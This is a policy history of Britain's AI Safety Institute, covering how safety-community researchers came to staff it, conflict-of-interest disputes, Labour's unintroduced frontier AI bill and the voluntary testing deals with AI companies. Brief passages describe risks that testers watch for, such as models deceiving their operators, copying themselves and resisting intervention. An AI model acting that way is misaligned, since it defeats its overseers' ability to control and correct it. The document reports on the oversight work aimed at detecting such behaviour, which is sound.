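# Britain's AI Safety Institute and Labour's Deferred Frontier AI Bill

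## Background: frontier AI, the safety community and how a British law is made

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and some of its staff came from a community of researchers who fear catastrophic harm from AI. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it can test only what developers agree to share. Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. By early December 2026 its ministers had introduced no bill, which raises the question of whether the institute took the place of a law.

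### Frontier AI and the harms people fear from it

Frontier AI means AI models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The phrase entered British policy in 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit that Sunak hosted that November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, uses this definition and gives as examples the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. A developer builds such a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model processes millions or billions of documents and learns to predict the next word. Most of its abilities, and most of the computing cost, come from this phase. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on smaller, curated material so that it behaves as intended.

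A model at the frontier in 2023 no longer counts as frontier AI once better ones arrive, so a law that used the term would need a threshold that somebody keeps up to date. Few firms develop these models because of the cost. In 2023 the most capable cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, and officials expected that to reach hundreds of millions or even billions. With so few developers, a government can consider rules for them that leave the rest of the AI industry alone. Definitions differ on narrow systems. The discussion paper left out powerful systems with one narrow skill, such as DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, while *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, also included narrow systems with harmful abilities.

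British officials sort the risks of AI into societal harms (bias, lost jobs, false information), misuse, and risks from the systems' own autonomy. The safety community concentrates on severe forms of misuse and on loss of control. Misuse means that someone with bad intentions gets help from a model that they could not easily get elsewhere, such as help breaking into computer networks or making a biological or chemical weapon. Loss of control means that the people overseeing a system can no longer constrain what it does. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists warning signs that testers should look for, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself without help, and adapt when people try to intervene. It also calls for testers to watch for models that help build stronger models, since that could compress years of progress into a short time.

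The likelihood of these harms has been disputed from the start. The discussion paper acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, cites studies suggesting that models at the level of GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave lay people mild help towards a biological attack and gave experts none. It describes the models of mid-2025 as more concerning, partly because OpenAI itself rated its o1 and o3 models a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2023 there was much less evidence for loss of control, and the case for taking that risk seriously rested mostly on arguments about what more capable systems would do.

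### The safety community and effective altruism

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, organisations and funders whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In Britain it grew up around the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and his Future of Humanity Institute housed a research group that later became independent as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Think tanks such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience raised the concern in Westminster, and some of the community worked inside AI companies, including London's DeepMind. Ritchie and his co-authors wrote their history for the Centre for the Governance of AI. It is detailed and useful, but they are not neutral, since they argue in it for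 a frontier AI regulator.

Two open letters in 2023 spread these worries well beyond the universities. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell signed. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, signed it, as did the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The three executives met Sunak that month, so Downing Street was hearing about extinction from the companies as well as from academics.

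Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape in Oxford around 2010, and its founders included the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its adherents compare causes by how much is at stake, how much difference extra money or workers would make, and how few people are already working on the problem. A catastrophe that might end humanity scores very high even if it is improbable, and in the 2010s hardly anybody worked on AI as a possible cause of one. So the movement's donors funded much of the early research. The largest was Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since 2025), an American funder that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The movement's careers charity, 80,000 Hours, encouraged graduates to enter the field.

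The AI safety community and the effective altruism movement only partly overlap. Effective altruists also pay for malaria nets and campaign for farm animals, while Hinton and Russell came to fear AI through their own scientific work. People can work on AI safety without sharing the movement's ethics or taking its money.

Many people in Britain thought the AI safety community had its priorities wrong. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. When researchers began to propose rules for frontier developers in 2023, critics objected that such rules would concentrate power and direct attention to speculative threats. The Commons technology committee, a cross-party group of MPs, took a middle position in 2024, saying that policy should not ignore the existential risk but should deal mainly with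 harms already present.

### Rules for the use of AI, none for its makers

Until 2024 British governments held that the state should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper published that March, was the definitive statement of this policy. It set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a means to contest decisions) and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, would look at AI in medical devices, and the data protection regulator at AI that handles personal data. Ministers created no AI regulator and gave the principles no legal force. They said they might later require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles, when parliamentary time allowed, but only if monitoring showed a need. They thought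 it was too early for specific rules on large models like those behind the recently released ChatGPT.

The arrangement works tolerably when a harm happens inside one sector and the firm using the AI could have prevented it, but badly for a model that thousands of firms use for different things. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's reply to the white paper's consultation, illustrates the problem with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that a British company built on a foreign developer's model, and the tool discriminates against a candidate. The law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, sometimes the toolmaker, and hardly ever the developer, though the fault may lie in the developer's training data. Ministers conceded that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that their developers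 faced "the least clear legal responsibilities" of anyone in the chain.

Funding was another weakness. The government offered regulators £10 million to build up their knowledge of AI. The Commons technology committee calculated that if this were split evenly among the 14 regulators whom ministers had asked for AI plans, each share would equal about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that reviewed the debate at the time of the 2024 election. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, called the whole scheme "toothless exhortation".

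Other governments were by then regulating developers directly. The European Union's AI Act imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and President Joe Biden ordered American developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. Sunak also said before the Bletchley summit that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and the institute was his response. But in the same speech he declined to "rush to regulate", asking how ministers could write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood.

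The 2024 reply turned that reluctance into a set of conditions. Ministers expected that every country would eventually want binding rules for the developers of the most capable models, and they sketched whom British rules would cover, using the computing power spent on training and a model's scores on tests of risky abilities. Before they would legislate, however, they would have to conclude that:

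- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- they had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- binding rules would cut the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

These conditions were demanding, and all of them had to be met at once. Clear evidence that a model was dangerous would not have been enough if ministers had no targeted remedy or feared that acting would deter investment. The conditions had no date and no measurable test, and the only judges were the ministers who would have to act. The Commons committee saw the difficulty and asked the next government to report to Parliament every quarter on whether the conditions held. The approach was also circular,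 because ministers said they would legislate once understanding of the risks had matured, but gave the job of developing that understanding to the institute, which was not a regulator and relied on the companies' goodwill for access.

### From a manifesto pledge to an Act

Labour's manifesto replaced those conditions with a promise. A manifesto is not legally binding, and a promise has to pass through several stages before it obliges a company to do anything. But a manifesto promise makes a bill harder to block, because by the Salisbury convention the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, does not vote down on principle a bill that the governing party promised to voters.

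The responsible department usually consults first. It may publish a green paper, which puts forward options, or a white paper, which sets out proposals that ministers have largely settled. The process can be slow. The consultation on the 2023 white paper ran for 12 weeks, and the UK government replied more than ten months after publishing the white paper. Ministers can repeat this stage, or skip it, since no general rule obliges them to consult before they legislate.

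The bill then needs a place in the legislative programme. Parliament works in sessions of about a year, sometimes much longer, and has time for a limited number of bills in each. A Cabinet committee chooses among the departments' bids, and government lawyers turn the chosen policies into legal text. The King's Speech, which ministers write and the King reads out, opens the session and lists the bills the government intends to introduce. It may also mention an aim without attaching a bill, which commits the government to very little.

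A government bill begins with its introduction, or first reading, a formality at which the government publishes the text. At second reading the House debates the bill's principle. A committee then goes through the clauses line by line, the whole House considers amendments at report stage, and third reading is the last stage in that House. The other House repeats these stages, the two exchange amendments until they agree, and the King gives royal assent. The Act may still leave ministers to decide when its parts take effect and to fill in details by regulation. A frontier AI law with thresholds that change over time would almost certainly do so.

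A government with a secure majority seldom loses a bill after introducing it. A promised bill is far more vulnerable before then. Ministers can consult again, wait for other countries, or fail to secure time for it in the parliamentary session, and Parliament has no text to amend or vote on. Backbenchers and peers can introduce private member's bills, but few of these become law without the government's help.

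Bills can also be delayed or lost for lack of time. Theresa May's ministers proposed a regulator for online harms in April 2019, but the Online Safety Act did not pass until October 2023, under the fourth prime minister to handle it. By then the job had gone to Ofcom, the existing communications regulator. A bill that has not finished its passage is lost when Parliament dissolves for an election, as the Conservatives' data protection bill was in 2024. In August 2023 the Commons technology committee urged ministers to put a narrow AI law into that November's King's Speech, but they did not. The committee had warned that, because of the coming election, leaving it out would mean no such law before the end of 2025.

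A pledge can also lose its owner. Responsibility for AI has passed through several hands since Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. Its head, the technology secretary, would have brought in the frontier AI bill. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished both the department and the post, and according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, he made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. Narayan answers to two departments, as Eastern Eye's *Burnham keeps Mahmood and Nandy as Narayan joins cabinet* set out, while the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

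| From | Prime minister | Ministers responsible for AI | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Michelle Donelan, technology secretary (Chloe Smith stood in from April to July 2023) | DSIT |
| July 2024 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | DSIT |
| September 2025 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Liz Kendall, technology secretary; Kanishka Narayan, junior minister for AI and online safety | DSIT |
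| July 2026 | Andy Burnham (Labour) | Kanishka Narayan, minister of state for AI, attending Cabinet; Jonathan Reynolds, business, innovation, science and trade secretary | Cabinet Office and Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

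## How people from the safety community came to staff the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute grew out of a plan with broader aims. On 24 April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt for their own products. They wanted it to speed up Britain's own work on these models, secure "sovereign" capabilities that did not depend on foreign companies, and encourage people to adopt safe models. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the cross-party House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, gives a dated account of how this plan became, in about six months, a body concerned almost wholly with safety.

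Sunak announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June 2023, and eleven days later his government named Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual review of AI research since 2018. In April he had warned in the Financial Times that the race to build "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and would have the same freedom to make quick decisions that ministers had given the Vaccine Taskforce during the pandemic.

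On 7 September the group became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak announced in October that he would put it on a longer-term basis as the AI Safety Institute, and he did so at the summit on 1 and 2 November. Promoting AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities remained ordinary policy work in DSIT. Because the Institute was meant to find dangerous abilities in the newest models, rather than spread AI through hospitals and small firms, it needed people who had already looked for such abilities. In 2023 many of them belonged to the safety community.

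Ministers promised the institute about £400 million to the end of the decade, including £100 million for the two financial years from April 2023. Its budget for the first of those years was £35.5 million. Only 13.4% of that, or about £4.8 million, was for day-to-day spending, which usually covers salaries and administration, and the rest was capital.

### How the hiring worked

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate in April to advise the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. His supervisor, the Cambridge researcher David Krueger, soon joined the Taskforce as well. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that after 11 weeks its team had more than 50 years of combined experience, some of it gained at DeepMind, Microsoft, and three American non-profit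 or university AI safety groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Much of the recruiting was personal. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, the third progress report, recalled that he and Rajkumar did the first hiring themselves in July 2023. One candidate told them they might get some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Irving joined seven months later. On a trip to California, Hogarth also learned that, without his knowledge, AI researchers had been urging their contacts to join and others had been using their goodwill with company leaders to help the Taskforce. Matt Clifford, an investor who represented Sunak in the summit preparations, made a public appeal at an effective altruism conference in London that June, encouraging anyone who cared about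 AI safety to join the government or go there on secondment.

Pay was the main obstacle. Hogarth told peers on 12 September that the private sector was offering his candidates ten times as much (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second progress report, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." It could also offer early access to the large companies' models, which the companies had promised in June, and the use of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer planned for Bristol. Recruits otherwise joined on ordinary departmental terms, subject to DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy and the rules that restrict the jobs former officials may take.

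The Taskforce competed for staff on mission rather than pay, which probably shaped its workforce as much as any choice the recruiters made. A researcher who thinks AI might kill many people has much more reason to give up most of their salary to test it than an equally qualified researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Members of the safety community could therefore apply in disproportionate numbers without anyone at the Taskforce preferring them.

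The advertising reached them easily too. The Taskforce posted its vacancies on LinkedIn and collected expressions of interest through an online form. Members of the effective altruism movement shared the recruitment notices on its forum, where a later post advertised more than 20 openings at the new institute. Someone also reposted the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* on LessWrong, a discussion site that many in the safety community read. The movement's careers charity, 80,000 Hours, lists the institute on its job board. Its page *UK Government, AI Security Institute* showed six openings in June 2026 and linked to the charity's article on preventing an AI-related catastrophe. This is weak evidence about the institute's intentions, because the charity can list any vacancy it chooses, but it does mean that people in the movement were unlikely to miss one.

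Other people joined without becoming employees. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment to develop tests of social effects. They ran the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways for the public to help govern technology. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, arranged to work one day a week in DSIT's policy teams before the summit, but not in the Taskforce.

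The Taskforce also brought in outside evaluators as partners. By the end of October it had 11, of which four were plainly part of the safety community. One was ARC Evals (now METR), which had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. The other three were Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in language models. The remaining seven partners included the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the London AI company Faculty and the American research organisation RAND. The network had more than 20 members by February 2024.

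The seven founding members of Hogarth's advisory board included two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and three senior national security figures, among them Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The others were Clifford, as vice chair, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Hogarth brought in Ollie Ilott, a career civil servant, to direct the staff. Ilott had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, earlier, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team.

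### Counting years of experience

Unusually, Hogarth judged his own performance by the combined number of years his researchers had worked on frontier AI. He called this the institute's core measure and published the total in each of his first three reports.

| Date | Researchers | Years of frontier AI experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | |
| September 2023 | 10 | over 50 | 4 |
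| October 2023 | not given | 150 | 11 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 | over 20 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given | not given |

The team's total years of experience tripled in the seven weeks before the summit, then rose only from 150 to 168 between November and January. Two of the best-known recruits, Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, stepped back around then, and the total does not separate arrivals from departures. A single hire can also change the total considerably. Irving's eight years in machine learning were equal to almost half of that winter's increase.

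Hogarth never defined a year of frontier AI experience. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers he counted in the same report, they averaged more than seven years each. OpenAI had released GPT-3, the first language model close to modern scale, less than four years earlier, so the total presumably includes work on older kinds of machine learning. It leaves out knowledge of biological weapons, hacking and how people behave when they talk to chatbots, all of which the institute needed for its tests, as well as the civil servants who kept the organisation running. The total was a reasonable measure of whether Whitehall could understand the companies' technical staff, but it doesn't show where the researchers came from or what they believed.

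The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, dropped the measure and gave only a headcount of more than 30 technical researchers. Hogarth's target was 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Reports of that target already differed in February, when DSIT told the trade press that the institute had 24 researchers and would triple that number, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*. The May report also announced a San Francisco office, so that the institute could recruit people who did not want to leave California, and a partnership that would let it exchange staff with Canada's new institute.

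### Who the senior people were

The institute has not published a breakdown of its staff by background, so the best evidence is about the people it named. The table lists their public ties to the safety community. Some of the financial details come from Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by The Citizens, a non-profit that reports on data and democracy.

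| Person | Role and dates | Earlier post | Documented tie to the safety community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair from June 2023, unpaid | Investor and co-founder of Plural | Public warnings about extinction; had invested in the AI safety company Conjecture |
| Yarin Gal | Research director from September 2023 | Associate professor at Oxford, a post he kept | None in the official announcements |
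| David Krueger | Helped plan the research programme from September 2023; left by February 2024 | Assistant professor at Cambridge | Researched AI alignment with Open Philanthropy money; called himself "EA-adjacent" |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director from October 2023; stepped back by February 2024 | Head of Humane Intelligence; earlier led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team | None in the official announcements |
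| Jade Leung | Joined October 2023; chief technology officer from May 2024 | Led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Career in the governance of advanced AI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, announced February 2024 | Led Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team | Career in AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director for societal impacts, announced February 2024 | Professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford | None in the official announcements; worked with DeepMind in its early days |
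| Paul Christiano | Adviser from September 2023 | Head of the Alignment Research Center; earlier ran OpenAI's language model alignment team | Leading alignment researcher; former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Yoshua Bengio | Adviser from September 2023 | Professor at Montreal and founder of the AI institute Mila | Prominent voice on AI risk; Open Philanthropy gave Mila $2.4 million |

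Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The people who worked on it were a small, closely connected group. Irving's best-known idea is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human judges, in the hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. He proposed it in 2018 with two OpenAI colleagues, Christiano and Dario Amodei, who is now chief executive of Anthropic.

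That history makes it hard to sort the staff into separate groups. Irving and Leung came from AI companies, but they had worked on safety and governance there, so they also count as members of the safety community. Krueger was both an academic and a member of that community. Gal and Summerfield were academics whose official biographies suggest more conventional scientific careers. Chowdhury came from research on bias and accountability, a field whose members have often criticised the safety community for neglecting present harms. Ilott and the national security officials came from government.

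It is partly true that the safety community staffed the institute. Four of the nine people in the table (Krueger, Leung, Irving and Christiano) came from that community, as did a good part of the early technical team and about a third of the first partners. Hogarth and Bengio belonged to it more loosely, since they shared its fears but had made their names elsewhere. The board's national security members, the civil service managers and two of the three research directors in February 2024 came from outside it.

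The claim that the institute was staffed by effective altruists has much weaker support. The two people in the table with the best-documented links to effective altruism were Christiano, a part-time adviser, and Krueger, who stayed for about six months. By mid-2024 neither was among the institute's research leaders. Some of the technical staff may well have been effective altruists, but the institute's progress reports did not include their names or views.

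### The press investigations

In September 2023, a week after the Taskforce announced its board and partners, Politico published an article on the effective altruism movement's influence over Sunak's AI policy. Its reporters traced the partners' funding. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. ARC Evals was part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which had taken $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.25 million from the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose exchange had collapsed. The Alignment Research Center promised to return Bankman-Fried's money. The movement had also funded the companies under scrutiny. Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI with $30 million in 2017, and people linked to the movement had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic.

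Critics drew different conclusions from this. Mhairi Aitken, who studies AI ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, thought that talk of extinction distracted from harms such as bias and invasions of privacy, and that the Taskforce should have been listening to the communities those harms affect. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, who shared the fear of extinction, complained that the movement's closeness to the AI companies had made its members subservient to them. Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to groups like his own sending people into government, because the public could not trust them to regulate fairly if they had deep connections to the bodies they would regulate.

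The government denied that effective altruism had influenced its policy, and a spokesperson said that Clifford was not part of the core movement. Michael Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, pointed out that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of the groups it funded were supporting strong regulation against industry's objections. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, doubted that the lobbying had improved at all and thought instead that the world had got worse.

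Levine's reply deals fairly well with the charge that the movement was working for the companies, but it does not address Aitken's complaint, because people can be independent of industry and still concentrate on one kind of danger. The funding also reveals less than it seems to, since in 2023 a government looking for outside groups that could test for severe AI risks would have struggled to find many that Open Philanthropy had not funded.

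The Byline Times article focused on individuals. Entrepreneur First, which Clifford co-founded, had raised £130 million the year before from investors including DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google had given Bengio's institute about $10 million since 2016. Krueger had personally received around $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Christiano had been advising Open Philanthropy when it made its $30 million grant to OpenAI, where he worked at the time, and his research centre was now a Taskforce partner. DSIT did not answer when The Citizens asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, or how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice.

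Those two questions deserved answers. An adviser with shares in a company whose models the Taskforce was going to test would have had a clear conflict of interest, and so might one who advised on which partners to choose while running one of them. The rest of the article is weaker. Byline Times described effective altruism as centred on "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, which is only one of the movement's ideas. It treated grants from Google and Open Philanthropy as the same kind of taint, although they might influence an adviser in opposite directions. It identified no decision that these connections had changed.

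### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth, the chair, had the clearest financial conflict. He had invested in Anthropic and Conjecture, and in Faculty, which became one of the Taskforce's partners. When he was appointed, the government announced that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe.

When he gave evidence in September, he said that he and Sarah Munby, the most senior official in DSIT, had gone through all his investments, worked out which ones related to the Taskforce's work, and agreed what to do about each. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then selling valuable shares to do it. Baroness Stowell, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, thanked him and advised him to have the details published for his own protection. She then wrote to Munby about the matter in September and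 November.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the government's turn towards safety. But it criticised ministers for setting no deadline to confirm publicly that the sales were complete, and for disclosing too little about the other arrangements. It asked for a public statement within six months of a high-profile appointee starting, which for Hogarth would have meant by December 2023.

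Selling shares removes a financial motive, but it does not address the other concern about the Taskforce, that its members thought alike. Britain has rules for declaring investments, but a shared outlook is harder to declare and is not an offence.

### The peers' warnings

The peers had raised the question of outlook with Hogarth. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, observed that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She contrasted it with the inquiry that led to Britain's law on human embryos, which was chaired by a philosopher, Mary Warnock, rather than a biologist. Harding also thought Hogarth was building a single-discipline team, when great innovations usually happen where disciplines meet.

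Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for 11 weeks. He pointed to Stokes-Lampard as a voice from outside security and AI research, and argued that bringing intelligence officials together with machine-learning researchers already mixed disciplines. His main defence was that the team had to take things in order. People in the field were warning him of rising risks in cyberattacks and biology, the summit was seven weeks away, and a start-up that tries to do everything at once, he argued, tends to do nothing. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who gave evidence beside him, supported the effort but said that a separate central team absorbs expertise quickly and then struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation.

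On 2 February 2024, the committee reported that government attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". As part of its evidence, it noted that while ministers were building up the Taskforce, they had closed the AI Council, which had advised on AI's growth and use since 2019, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that ministers had "pivoted" and were letting earlier plans on skills and support for industry slip.

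Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied that he had closed the two groups for the sake of agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. He admitted that the government's tone had veered between innovation and risk. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought the work had remained balanced, whatever the rhetoric. The committee acknowledged programmes that supported her view, including research grants and a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI, though that sum was tiny compared with the institute's budget.

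The committee also called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". The term usually means that an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to oversee it, but the peers also applied it to a dominant intellectual viewpoint that is not systematically challenged. They asked DSIT and the regulators to guard against both. Their suggestions included measuring how new policies affected competition, having people argue against proposals, and publishing draft technical standards for comment. They wanted ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers, and more secondments from industry, universities and civil society.

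The peers on the committee thought fears for human survival exaggerated and a catastrophe unlikely within three years, and they wanted the government to be less preoccupied with extreme danger. They also wanted firmer law against it, including compulsory safety tests for high-risk models, because relying on voluntary promises from a few firms "would be naïve". Some critics of the institute leave out this second part of the committee's argument.

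Hogarth announced Summerfield's appointment in a report published three days after the committee's. Putting a cognitive scientist in charge of research on societal effects partly answered Harding's complaint, but Hogarth's report also announced that Chowdhury, the director who had come from AI ethics, would be stepping back. Stowell was not satisfied with the government's formal response in May. She wrote to Donelan that day, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, and Computer Weekly reported that she complained, among other things, of inaction against regulatory capture in public bodies. The House of Lords did not debate the committee's findings until 21 November 2024, after the Conservatives had lost office, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee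 Report)* (2024).

### Sunak's job at Anthropic

Questions about people moving between government and AI companies returned in September 2025, when Sunak asked for clearance to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, an official watchdog, before taking such jobs. *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee's letter of advice, sets out what he had done in office that might have helped Anthropic and what he could do for the company now.

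The watchdog cleared Sunak over his conduct in office. He had met Anthropic once, at the round table with three AI company chiefs in May 2023, and had no one-to-one meetings with it as prime minister. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. The watchdog therefore did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward. Sunak said Anthropic approached him after he gave up the Conservative leadership, and that he would donate his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had founded.

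The members were more concerned about what came next. Sunak had led the government that created the institute, and Anthropic was by then working with the institute on research and evaluation under an agreement signed in February 2025. Governments were still arguing about how to regulate AI, and a former prime minister could open doors. The committee imposed these conditions:

- he must never use privileged information from his time in office;
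- until two years after he left office, he must not lobby the British government for Anthropic, or use his contacts to influence policy or win it funding;
- for the same period he must not advise the company on bids or contracts with the government;
- for the same period he must confine himself to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid subjects that conflicted with his work as prime minister;
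- for the same period he must not initiate any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

Anthropic agreed in writing. The two years ran from Sunak's last day as prime minister. He had been out of office for 14 months when he joined the company, so the time-limited conditions covered only about his first ten months there. They lapsed in July 2026, the month Burnham became prime minister. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and House of Commons rules forbid Sunak to lobby for pay as long as he remains an MP.

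## How the institute tests AI models without legal powers

Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI signed a similar one that July. These memorandums set out what the parties intend to do but are not legally binding. The institute gets access to models through voluntary arrangements like these and cannot legally compel a company that changes its mind. The arrangements have mostly worked, but they broke down in the institute's first months and again in September 2026, when the American government was also involved.

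### What the companies promised

Sunak announced the first promise in June 2023, when Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. He did not say how early the access would be, or how much of a model his researchers would see.

At the Bletchley summit that November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, but no company signed it. The companies made their promise in a separate session on the second day, where a smaller group of governments met the leading developers, and the only record of it was a statement by the chair. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed, were more exact. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at the start of the next summit, in Seoul.

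| | Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Leading developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft | Sixteen at first, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates |
| Outside testing | Companies and governments would work together on tests of the next generation of models, before and after release | Companies would take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
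| Access for the British institute | No company promised to submit every model, or to do so by a set time | None promised |
| Who decides what is too dangerous | Not settled | Each company, by setting its own thresholds for severe risk |
| What follows if a model is too dangerous | Nothing promised | The company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds |
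| Publication | Governments hoped to share results with one another where relevant | Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, but could hold back sensitive commercial information |
| Legal force | None | None |

The strongest promise in either document is the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model if its risks cannot be controlled. It is also the hardest for an outsider to enforce, because the company sets the risk threshold, assesses the model against it and decides whether its own precautions are good enough.

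The Seoul text also lists outside evaluators whose results a company should consider, including independent third parties, the company's "home government", and other bodies which that government thinks appropriate. This detail mattered more in 2026 than it did at the time. The home government of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta is the United States government, so any of them could have given a model to American officials and refused it to British ones without breaking the commitment.

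In April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed the institute anything close to pre-release testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a good idea but very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American safety institute.

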